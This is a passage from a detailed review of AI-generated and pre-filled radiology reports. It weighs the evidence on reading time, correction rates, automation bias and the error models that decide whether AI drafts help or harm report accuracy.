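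The readers also became more willing to approve a draft without changing it. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that the share rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Overall, they approved 68.9% of drafts for normal images and 52.6% for abnormal ones. The model presumably did not improve during the experiment, so either the readers' standards or trust changed, or the later images were easier. Hong's team found that the higher approval rate did not necessarily make the final reports more or less accurate.

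The two papers may share readers and cases. Both experiments had five radiologists, and one used 758 public radiographs while the other used 756. The later paper's model is KARA-CXR, which AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* attributes to Soombit.ai, the company behind AIRead. The overlap is unconfirmed, but unless it is ruled out, it is safer not to count the papers as two independent results.

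### An early test with planted errors

Unlike these studies, a small pilot by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, controlled which mistakes the drafts contained by simulating the AI. The researchers took 20 chest CT scans that already had reports and used GPT-4 to insert the reported findings into a normal report template. In half the cases, GPT-4 then introduced one to three errors, such as adding a false finding or omitting a real one.

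A board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported all 20 scans, half by editing a draft and half by editing a template with normal default text. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the draft.

Most of the gain again came from one reader, whose average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds. The second reader's average fell from 361 to 322 seconds. The third reader's average rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, although their median fell slightly.

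An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The average was 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, or about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant.

Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts may save time without making reports less accurate, but the pilot had too few errors to establish this. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more. Only about 15 reports started from drafts with planted errors, which test whether readers notice when the AI is wrong. The published results also don't include how many planted errors the readers removed, which would have been the most direct measure of whether they notice.

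The software's display could have affected which errors the readers noticed, because it highlighted all text that described an abnormality, whether or not the text was correct. In the invented case, the false opacity would be highlighted and would attract a second look, while "No pneumothorax" would look like every other normal sentence.

The drafts were also probably easier to work with than real AI drafts, because they came from human reports. Four members of the research team worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that one of them had co-founded.

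### How good the drafts are before anyone edits them

When a draft needs fewer corrections, less depends on the radiologist noticing errors, so several groups have rated AI reports unedited. Northwestern did this early, for chest radiographs in its emergency department. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (2023), emergency doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between AI reports and those of the hospital's radiologists. They rated the AI reports higher than those of an outside teleradiology service.

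The most widely quoted figures come from Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. They trained a model on 8.8 million chest radiographs and reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 other radiographs. Four radiologists decided whether they would sign each report without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of those written by radiologists and 29.6% of those from GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model.

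Radiologists would have changed more than a quarter of the reports that other radiologists had written: they found 73.3% of those reports acceptable as written, compared with 70.5% of the AI drafts. An unacceptable draft is therefore not necessarily dangerous. It may lack a detail or use a phrase that the rater dislikes.

Error ratings for AI and human reports were also close. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), a systematic review by a separate group in Beijing, reports that raters found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of their assessments of human ones. They found false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. Each radiograph received four ratings, so the 8,580 assessments behind each percentage are not 8,580 independent cases.

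Hong and colleagues also report that the model detected 181 of 190 pneumothoraces, or 95.3%. This high rate covers pneumothoraces of all sizes, so it is a poor guide to how well the model detects small apical ones on bedside images.

A good result for one model doesn't apply to others. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the radiographs of 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three thoracic radiologists rated the five AI reports and the original radiologist's report for each patient, in random order and without knowing who or what had written each one.

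| Source | Median length | Acceptable unchanged | Acceptable with minor changes at most | Serious disagreement | Unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 words | 43.5% | 74.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 words | 58.2% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 words | 42.9% | 71.4% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 words | 37.3% | 65.6% | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 words | 39.7% | 63.7% | 25.9% | 12.3% |
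| Lingshu | 32 words | 25.3% | 41.1% | 43.0% | 11.0% |

A serious disagreement means the rater thought the report contained a clinically important mistake that a radiologist should not have made. An unsupported statement is one that nobody could derive from a single frontal radiograph, such as a comparison with an earlier image. For a young man with a large pneumothorax, MedVersa's report included an invented statement about communication with a physician, and Lingshu's report missed the pneumothorax.

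A radiologist can delete a draft's mention of a phone call they never made without looking at the image, but to correct a missed pneumothorax, they have to find it themselves. They would also have to read 275 words from MedGemma to check one radiograph, when their colleagues usually wrote five words.

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but the comparison is not entirely even. The human reports were very short, and residents wrote those from roughly the first two years. The research team included someone from Soombit.ai, AIRead's developer. On the other hand, the models had no clinical history, and the raters didn't know which reports were AIRead's.

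The percentages depend heavily on who is rating. Raters accepted radiologists' own reports unchanged 73.3% of the time in one study and 43.5% in the other. A hospital can therefore compare AI and human scores only if the same raters gave them for the same images.

### How much of the research covers edited drafts

Most research rates the AI's unedited text, which doesn't show what a radiologist would sign after editing it. Huang, Zhu and Ni searched for studies up to May 2026 and included 101 from radiology and related fields such as endoscopy. In 66 of them, the AI worked alone and people judged the output afterwards. Only 15 examined clinicians working with AI text as they wrote, and only five were prospective or took place in real workflows.

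The review rated no study as having a low risk of bias. One problem was that researchers seldom explained what they did with failed or unusable outputs. If a model produces nonsense for one image in 50 and the researchers leave those images out, its average score will be too high, and the study will omit the time a radiologist would lose on them.

Huang, Zhu and Ni did not pool the results, because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload, and all of that evidence came from non-randomised studies. Random assignment, as in the study of the DeepSeek-powered system, would remove the doubt about whether the choice of cases affected Northwestern's results.

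## When pre-filling saves time and when it costs time

AI drafts saved one of Northwestern's four heaviest users almost a minute per report and made little difference to the other three. AI shortens some parts of the reporting process and adds others, which helps to explain such results.

### A simple account of reporting time

Without AI, a radiologist spends time $R$ reading the images and time $W$ writing the report. With a draft or a pre-filled form, they still read the images, but instead of writing they spend time $V$ checking the AI's version. A share $p$ of these versions need correcting, which takes an average of $F$ each time. The average times per report are

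$$T_{\text{without AI}} = R + W, \qquad T_{\text{with AI}} = R + V + pF$$

$R$ appears in both, so the AI saves time when $V + pF$ is smaller than $W$, or

$$p < \frac{W - V}{F}$$

Suppose that writing takes 60 seconds, checking 20 and a correction 70. The limit is then (60 − 20)/70, or about 57%.

| Share of drafts that need correcting | Checking plus average correction | Compared with 60 s of writing |
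|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 s | 26 s saved |
| 40% | 48 s | 12 s saved |
| 57% | 60 s | No difference |
| 80% | 76 s | 16 s lost |

Correcting a draft can take longer than writing the whole report, as it does here, because the radiologist has to find the wrong words, replace them and update the Impression to match. A radiologist who sees that a draft is poor can instead delete it and dictate from scratch, which would bring $F$ down to about 60 seconds and raise the limit to 67%.

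AI drafts slow radiologists down if checking them takes longer than writing the reports, even when the drafts are always right. The emergency radiologists in Seoul whose reports had a median length of five words had very little writing to save. Drafts can save time even when every one needs some editing, provided the corrections are quick. This may be why some radiologists at Northwestern became faster although they changed a lot of the text.

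The correction rate $p$ can be high in practice. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital accept or reject each finding that an AI proposed for the report. The radiologists agreed fully with the AI on only 51.1% of 1,054 chest radiographs, removed at least one finding in 46.7% and added one in 3.1%. With the invented times above, a correction rate of 49% would save only about 6 seconds per report. But rejecting a finding with a click takes much less than the 70 seconds assumed for editing, so a form like this one can still save time at a higher error rate than a prose draft can.

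The formula counts the corrections that radiologists make, which may be fewer than the errors in the drafts. A radiologist who misses the false opacity in the invented case spends no time correcting it, so careless checking makes pre-filling look more efficient.

### When reading time changes too

AI can also change $R$. A mark on the image may lead the radiologist straight to an abnormality, or the radiologist may stop looking sooner after seeing a result of "nothing found". Both shorten reading, but only the first is clearly an improvement, and reading time alone doesn't show which one happened. Either could explain why the novices in Aachen looked at the image for about half as long once the AI had filled in the template.

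Whether AI saves time also depends on when radiologists see its results. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review of AI for lung nodules (small round spots in the lung), reports that showing the AI's results from the start shortened reporting by 11% to 30%. When radiologists read the scan first and saw the results afterwards, reporting took 11% to 26% longer. In the second arrangement, the radiologist does a full reading and then a check, so $R$ can't shrink, but they also have their own opinion to compare with the AI's.

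### AI that shows findings but does not write them

When an AI product only displays its results, the radiologist still spends $W$, plus $V$ to check them. The product can save time only if it shortens reading by more than $V$, so the gains should be smaller and less reliable than with pre-filling.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, a 2021 study of 18,680 chest radiographs in daily practice in South Korea, found that average reading time was 13.3 seconds with the AI's results visible and 14.8 seconds with them hidden. The whole gain came from images in which the AI found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When the AI found an abnormality, radiologists took 18.6 seconds with its results and 18.4 without them, which was not a significant difference. The study suggests that radiologists decided faster after a negative result because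 they were more confident, whereas after a positive result they had a finding to verify and describe.

Part of the overall time saving came from easier cases in the months when radiologists could see the AI's results. The AI flagged 37.4% of the radiographs in those months and 44.5% in the others. Radiologists could also see the AI's scores in their worklist and may have picked out the normal images. If both periods had contained the same mix of cases, the saving would have been about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5. For intensive care patients like the one in the invented case, reading took about a second longer with AI, although this could be due to chance.

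An earlier version of the same software slowed radiologists down. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared radiographs from three Korean health screening centres before and after the software was introduced. Median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds. Radiologists became slower on normal images and slightly faster on abnormal ones, the opposite of the later result.

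The difference in display probably explains much of this. The screening centres' software put its results on a separate image, which the radiologist had to check before finishing each report. In the later study, radiologists could see from the worklist when the AI had found nothing. Most people at a screening centre are healthy, so checking the separate image added time to thousands of radiographs with nothing to find. The AI also flagged 20.1% of the radiographs, while the radiologists reported abnormalities in only 11.0%. More than half of the flagged images were false alarms in the radiologists' judgement. But the screening study had only one radiologist per centre and compared August 2020 with November 2019, so other changes may have contributed.

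Radiologists disagree about how much false alarms matter. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of RSNA, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiology down because someone has to check which detections are true. He thinks draft reports save time because the doctor doesn't start with a blank page. In the LungIMPACT trial, which used AI to prioritise chest radiographs, the people reporting the radiographs said they dismissed most false alarms quickly. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* concludes that the extra work depends on how well the user knows the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Both accounts can be right, since a false nodule on a CT scan may take much longer to rule out than a familiar artefact on a radiograph.

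### Chest CT in routine work

CT scans take longer to read, so there is more time to save. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review, includes two reader studies in which AI shortened radiologists' reading time. The median fell from 160 to 86 seconds per scan in one, and the mean fell from 132 to 98 seconds in the other.

A randomised trial in routine care found no such gain. *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* (Yee) describes how researchers at Seoul National University Hospital assigned 911 healthy adults to have their low-dose chest CT read with or without AI. Reading time averaged 187 seconds with AI and 172 without (p = 0.23). Radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people with AI and 32.6% without, and recommended follow-up scans about twice as often with AI. They had to examine and describe each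 extra nodule, so the AI may have increased $W$ as well as adding a check. Nobody in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer after about seven months, but that is too short a follow-up to show whether the extra findings were worthwhile.

The largest favourable result comes from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* covers a September 2026 analysis of 39,323 chest CT examinations from the year before and the year after the hospital introduced a nodule tool. The median time from opening a scan to authorising its report fell by 14.6% overall, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, but rose by 7.1% for emergency patients.

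It is unclear whether the AI's results entered these reports automatically. AuntMinnie describes a tool that finds, outlines and measures nodules. Neither AuntMinnie nor Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, mentions automatic entry. Both call the product Veye Lung Nodules, and its maker, DeepHealth, lists Veye Reporting as a separate application in *AI-assisted lung nodule detection on computed tomography*. This suggests that the hospital used the detection tool alone, but it could have used both. The result therefore doesn't show whether pre-filling is necessary to save time on CT.

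Hall reports that the largest saving, nearly 12 minutes, was on scans timed to the heartbeat. Doctors usually order these for a sharp view of the heart or the aorta, so it seems unlikely that a nodule tool alone saved so much time on them. The study had no comparison group of scans read without AI during the same period, so some other change in the department may have contributed.

HealthDay's *Integration of AI Platform Can Cut Time for Chest CT Interpretation* (2022) describes a smaller trial with a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned the scans of 390 outpatients in South Carolina to be read with or without an AI platform. Three chest and heart specialists read the scans an average of 93 seconds (22.1%) faster with AI. They saved 84 seconds on negative scans and 92 on those with significant new findings, so both normal and abnormal cases benefited. The platform analysed the heart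 and bones as well as the lungs, and may have replaced several measurements that radiologists would otherwise make by hand. Some of the researchers worked for Siemens.

### Getting used to the software

$V$ can fall with practice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for lung nodules. The software could also generate report text about the nodules, so the study did not test detection alone. To allow for general changes in speed, the researchers subtracted the change in reporting time for other CT scans, such as those of the head, from the change for chest scans.

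At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the AI saved 0.7 minutes per report in the first year and 2.66 minutes in the second. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had the software for only one year of the study, reports took 0.9 minutes longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Anzhen's radiologists were also more senior. A department that measures the effect after only a few months may underestimate the eventual time savings, but one hospital's second-year results are too little evidence to promise improvement elsewhere.

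Liu and colleagues' combined result, an increase of 0.86 minutes, is harder to interpret because the mix of hospitals changed. Before AI was introduced, 79% of the chest reports came from Tsinghua Changgung, where they took about 6 minutes. Afterwards, 75% came from Anzhen, where they had taken about 9 minutes even without AI. This shift probably accounts for much of the increase, because the statistical model adjusted for each hospital's overall speed but apparently not for Anzhen's slower chest reports specifically.

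### Three different clocks

"Reporting time" can refer to three things.

- Reading time is the time spent looking at the images and deciding what they show.
- Documentation time is the time spent dictating, typing, clicking and correcting.
- Turnaround time runs from a starting point such as the request or the scan until the final report is available, and includes all the waiting.

The first two are difficult to separate because radiologists alternate between looking and writing. Eye tracking can help, as in the Aachen experiment by Khoobi and colleagues, but hospital logs usually record only when someone opened a scan and finished with it. The Korean "reading times" and the Erasmus "reporting times" therefore both include some looking and some writing. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI for prostate scans, could not combine its studies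 because of this problem. The studies defined the measured time inconsistently, and it fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one, hardly changed in another and rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes in a third.

Pre-filling can improve one measure of time without noticeably changing another. If it saves 20 seconds of typing but the radiologist spends 20 seconds more checking the image, total working time stays the same even though documentation time falls. If a scan waits ten hours before anyone opens it, saving 20 seconds of work makes no noticeable difference to the doctor who requested it. Turnaround can also improve without anyone working faster, for instance if software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue.

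In the Singapore study, eight radiologists first reported chest radiographs in order of arrival without AI. At least four weeks later, they reported the same radiographs with software that sorted the images by urgency and entered the findings they accepted into a template. The median time from opening an image to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes.

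Most of the 794 minutes can't have come from faster reporting. Radiologists averaged about 132 images each. If they worked without a break at 2 minutes per image, the average image would wait a little over two hours. At 4 minutes per image, it would wait less than four and a half hours. The median wait without AI was 687 minutes, more than 11 hours. The first session used the department's live worklist, so the recorded wait probably included breaks, other work and time before some images had arrived. With AI, the same calculation gives a wait of about 35 minutes, close to the recorded median of 42.

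Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reporting session, and they warn against treating the result as a patient's waiting time. They also introduced the sorting and the report tool together, so they could not separate the two effects. Sorting clearly changed who waited, however. Without AI, urgency made no significant difference to turnaround, but with AI the median was 19 minutes for critical images and 64 for normal ones.

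This could disadvantage the patient in the invented case. The software classed a pneumothorax as critical and an effusion as only urgent. If the AI detected the effusion but missed the pneumothorax, it would put the image in the urgent group, where the median turnaround was 53 minutes.

### Which cases and readers gain most

In Singapore, pre-filling saved less time as the number of findings grew. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 14 seconds for images with no findings, 45 seconds for those with one and 68 seconds for those with three or more. Normal images need little checking, and the tool supplies a complete normal report. The exact savings are less certain, because the radiologists had seen the images before and the times without AI appear to be rounded to whole minutes. In a department whose templates already start with normal default text, pre-filling should save more time on abnormal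 images than on normal ones, provided the AI is usually right about the abnormal ones.

Experience can increase or reduce the benefit of pre-filling. The novices in Aachen and the general radiologists in the Swiss knee study gained more than their more experienced or specialised colleagues. At Erasmus, however, thoracic radiologists became 25% faster and general radiologists only 2.6%. Chest and heart specialists also gained the most in Singapore. Slow writers have more writing time ($W$) to save, while specialists can probably check a chest finding faster (a smaller $V$). Which group benefits more would then depend on whether writing or checking takes more time.

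### Where the saved time goes

The Erasmus researchers estimated that the AI could save about half of one full-time radiologist's work at 20,000 to 22,000 chest scans a year. The arithmetic is plausible, since saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans comes to about 1,030 hours. But the measured times included interruptions, so a hospital might not be able to reassign all of those hours.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans a day could save two hours, which could allow more patients or more time for complex cases. They calculated this as if every scan were a chest CT. Chest scans made up only 43% of the reports in their study, so on a similar mix of 50 scans the saving would be just under an hour.

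Opinions differ on how to use the time saved. In an editorial on the Erasmus study, Tae Iwasawa of Yokohama City University argued for richer, more quantitative reports rather than having fewer radiologists read more scans, according to AuntMinnie. The South Carolina researchers suggested talking to patients and referring doctors, teaching and research, according to Imaging Technology News (2022). None of the studies tracked what radiologists did with the time they saved.

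In the Korean study, radiologists saved 2.2 seconds on each image the AI considered normal and spent only 0.2 seconds longer on each one it flagged. This is limited evidence that they used little of the saved time to check flagged images more closely. If a hospital fills that time with more cases, radiologists will have less time for reports where the AI is wrong and checking takes longer than usual.

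## How errors in a pre-filled report are caught or missed

In the invented intensive care case, the AI reports an opacity in the right lung that isn't there and misses a small pneumothorax at the top of the same lung. The radiologist can correct both mistakes before signing the report, but has to notice each one in a different way.

When the AI reports an opacity that is not there, it appears in the form or draft as a statement to accept or reject. The radiologist looks at that part of the lung and decides whether it is whiter than it should be. This can be hard to judge on a bedside image, and the AI's entry may lead the radiologist to agree. If the false finding stays in the signed report, the intensive care doctor may treat a pneumonia that the patient does not have.

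If a pre-filled report misses a pneumothorax, it contains no statement about it for the radiologist to check, so they will find it only by searching the whole image, as they would have without AI. If they miss it too, nobody who reads only the signed report can tell that a finding is missing.

### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula gives the number of errors in the signed reports:

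$$E = D(1 - c) + N$$

$D$ is the number of errors in the AI drafts, $c$ is the share of them that radiologists correct, and $N$ is the number of errors that radiologists add. Suppose 100 AI drafts contain 20 errors ($D = 20$) and radiologists add 3 while editing ($N = 3$). Without AI, the same radiologists would have made 10 errors in 100 reports.

| Share corrected | AI errors left | Errors added | Total | Compared with 10 errors without AI |
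|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 fewer |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 fewer |
| 65% | 7 | 3 | 10 | No difference |
| 60% | 8 | 3 | 11 | 1 more |
| 45% | 11 | 3 | 14 | 4 more |

If $E_0$ is the number of errors without AI, the break-even correction rate is

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{E_0 - N}{D} = 1 - \frac{10 - 3}{20} = 65\%$$

Drafts with twice as many errors as human reports can still lead to better signed reports, but only if radiologists correct about two-thirds of the errors. If the drafts had 10 errors instead of 20, the break-even rate would be 30%. But radiologists may check less carefully when they rarely find a mistake, so the share they correct, $c$, could fall as the AI improves.

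The invented numbers are close to some real ones. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, cites a study by Tanno and colleagues that found 29 clinically significant errors per 100 AI reports and 10 per 100 original reports. If radiologists again added 3 errors per 100 reports, they would have to correct about 76% of the AI's errors to match the error rate of the original reports. Newer models may well make fewer errors.

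The formula counts every error equally, which can be misleading. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors that researchers had planted in chest and abdominal reports. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the false findings as insignificant. A department should therefore do the calculation separately for serious errors, because correcting 70% of all errors is a poor result if the remaining 30% include the missed pneumothoraces.

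### How often readers accept wrong suggestions

The best-known study of automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

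| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. Diagnostic Imaging reports that these 11 readers had an average of five months' experience.

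If radiologists corrected drafts at the rates in the last column, the worked example would end with about 19, 18 and 14 errors per 100 reports, all worse than the 10 without AI. These figures are too pessimistic as a forecast. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the first ten suggestions were meant to make it seem credible. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. But the review also warns that fluent, confident text may be more persuasive than its content deserves. If so, automation bias could be stronger with drafted prose than with a single rating, though none of the studies the review covers tested this.

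*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on whether it matters who gives the advice. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest radiographs. Each image came with a written diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI in half of the experimental conditions and from an experienced radiologist in the other half.

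Wrong advice made both groups significantly less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists' stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Each radiologist saw only two such cases, and nobody read an image without advice, so some of these results may reflect how hard the images were rather than how the radiologists responded to the advice.

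One of the difficult images showed a pneumothorax at the top of a lung, a broken rib and a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). Accuracy on it was generally low even with correct advice. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two other images, where readers had to know that abnormalities are easy to miss at the tops of the lungs and behind the heart. The invented patient's pneumothorax is in one of those places.

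### Later experiments

A test on brain scans supports the finding that inexperienced readers are the most vulnerable, and unlike the two earlier experiments, it included a comparison without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged a harmless variation in vessel shape, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

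This study and Dratsch and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but they differ on whether long experience removes it. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the study could have missed a moderate effect among the experts. The tasks also differed. An expert may recognise a common vessel variant at once, whereas choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories leaves more room for doubt.

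Breast screening provides a test closer to routine work, because a second radiologist often reviews the first one's decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first opinion came from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI.

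Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% vs. 85.0%). The AI detected as many cancers as human first readers but raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's errors (a higher $c$), but there were more errors to correct (a higher $D$).

This result seems to conflict with that of Gaube and colleagues, who found that the source of the advice made no difference. But they labelled the same advice as coming from different sources, whereas in screening the AI and the human readers made different mistakes. The AI's false alarms may have been easier to recognise.

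### Rejecting correct suggestions

Radiologists can also make a report worse by overruling an AI that is right. Five radiology societies warn of this in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calling it algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In the Aachen experiment, readers with the pre-filled form scored a κ of 0.71, while the AI alone scored 0.81. EMJ relates the readers' lower score to how the researchers introduced the AI, because radiologists may override even correct suggestions from a system they have heard is experimental.

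In the formula, rejecting a correct entry adds to $N$. If radiologists in the worked example wrongly rejected two more entries per 100 reports, $N$ would rise from 3 to 5 and the break-even correction rate from 65% to 75%. Telling radiologists to be more suspicious of AI could therefore raise both $c$ and $N$, with no overall benefit. In the breast screening study, second readers were better at overturning the AI's mistakes but also dismissed a few cancers that it had correctly flagged.

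The balance between the two failures probably varies by radiologist. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites research by Povyakalo and colleagues on computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on an image. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling normal from abnormal images, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An average over all readers would hide the drop among the best readers.

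### Why a missing finding may be harder to catch

Radiologists can check an opacity the AI reported by looking at one part of the lung, but they have to search the whole image for anything it missed. They may hope the AI has already done that search, and a report with no alert gives them no reason to look again.

The results from Aachen fit this explanation, since pre-filling reduced false findings more than missed ones. However, the AI may have been better at avoiding false findings than at detecting real ones.

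Language models often fail to notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check a doctor's notes against a transcript of the consultation. Each model scored pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single error, and the study measured how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

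People may not share this weakness with omissions when they can compare two texts. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in radiology. Twelve radiologists proofread reports with planted errors and, in total, caught 89 of 144 omissions (62%) and 60 of 96 wrong insertions (63%).

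However, these omissions were easier to find than a missed pneumothorax because the reports contained the evidence. In one example, the Findings described swelling and fluid in the sinuses, but the Impression read "Normal study". A careful reader could notice that mismatch without seeing the scan, but the invented patient's report has no such mismatch.

It is reasonable to expect that radiologists find omissions in AI drafts harder to catch than false findings, but there is little direct evidence for this so far. A direct test would plant both kinds of error in drafts and count how many of each radiologists correct with the images in front of them. Acosta and colleagues planted both in simulated drafts but did not publish those counts.

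### Reading the image before seeing the AI's version

A radiologist who forms an opinion first can compare it with the AI's. In the invented case, they might find the pneumothorax before reading the reassuring words "No pneumothorax". Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice only after reviewing a case themselves. They suggest that showing AI advice on request might reduce over-reliance, but they did not test this.

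This takes more time, as the lung nodule studies showed. Also, if radiologists must record their findings before they see the AI's, they do the writing that pre-filling was supposed to save. They could instead look at the image first and then open the pre-filled form, but that would leave no record of what they thought before they saw the AI's entries.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis (wear of the joint) on 50 knee radiographs, once without AI and once with it. In the AI session, the students entered a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. Since nobody saw the AI's answer first, the experiment can't show whether this order helped. Students are also a poor substitute for radiologists.

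The experiment is more useful as a warning about measuring correction rates. The images came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from its labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two residents grade the images again, and the panel found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to grade. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not a significant change.

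If the AI has learned mistakes in the labels, a person who repeats one counts as correct, and a person who rightly objects counts as wrong. A hospital could make the same error by testing an AI against the old reports it was trained on. The new panel was not a perfect standard either, because its members often disagreed about the exact grade before discussing the images.

### Confirming findings and showing confidence

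The Mainz form requires radiologists to click to accept or reject each AI finding. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) would extend this to the Impression, which the software would draft only from findings that the radiologist has confirmed or that are linked to evidence. If the radiologist rejected the false opacity, it would not reappear as "possible pneumonia" at the end of the report. This is a design proposal, not evidence that radiologists notice more errors when they have to click.

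Confirming each finding also doesn't help radiologists catch findings that the AI missed, because there is no button for those. In the Singapore study, radiologists removed findings from nearly half of the reports but seldom added one. The study can't show whether they seldom added findings because the AI rarely missed any or because they concentrated on the list in front of them.

Another idea is to show how confident the AI is. RSNA quotes Dratsch as recommending this, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. These are suggestions, not results of his experiment. Gaube and colleagues observed that doctors who relied on wrong advice tended to be less sure of their diagnosis, which gives some support to showing the AI's confidence. A display that marked the AI's answer as doubtful might prompt such doctors to look again.

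Confidence scores could help radiologists catch missing findings if the form also listed abnormalities that the AI had narrowly rejected. A line such as "pneumothorax: low probability" would at least prompt the radiologist to check the top of the lung. Such lines would also produce more false alarms, and they would not help when the AI had detected no sign of the abnormality.

### Automatic checks of the text

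Software can check a report after the radiologist has edited it. It can compare the Findings with the Impression, look for left-right errors, and flag contradictory statements. These checks are well suited to catching leftover default text, such as "No pneumothorax" in the Findings when the Impression mentions one.

In the worked example with a 60% correction rate, 11 errors remain, so a check would need to lead to only one more correction to match reporting without AI. But radiologists might rely on the check and read less carefully. If their own correction rate fell to 50%, 13 errors would remain and the check would need to lead to three more corrections.

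Several tests have measured how many errors such software finds.

| Software | Test | Errors found | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
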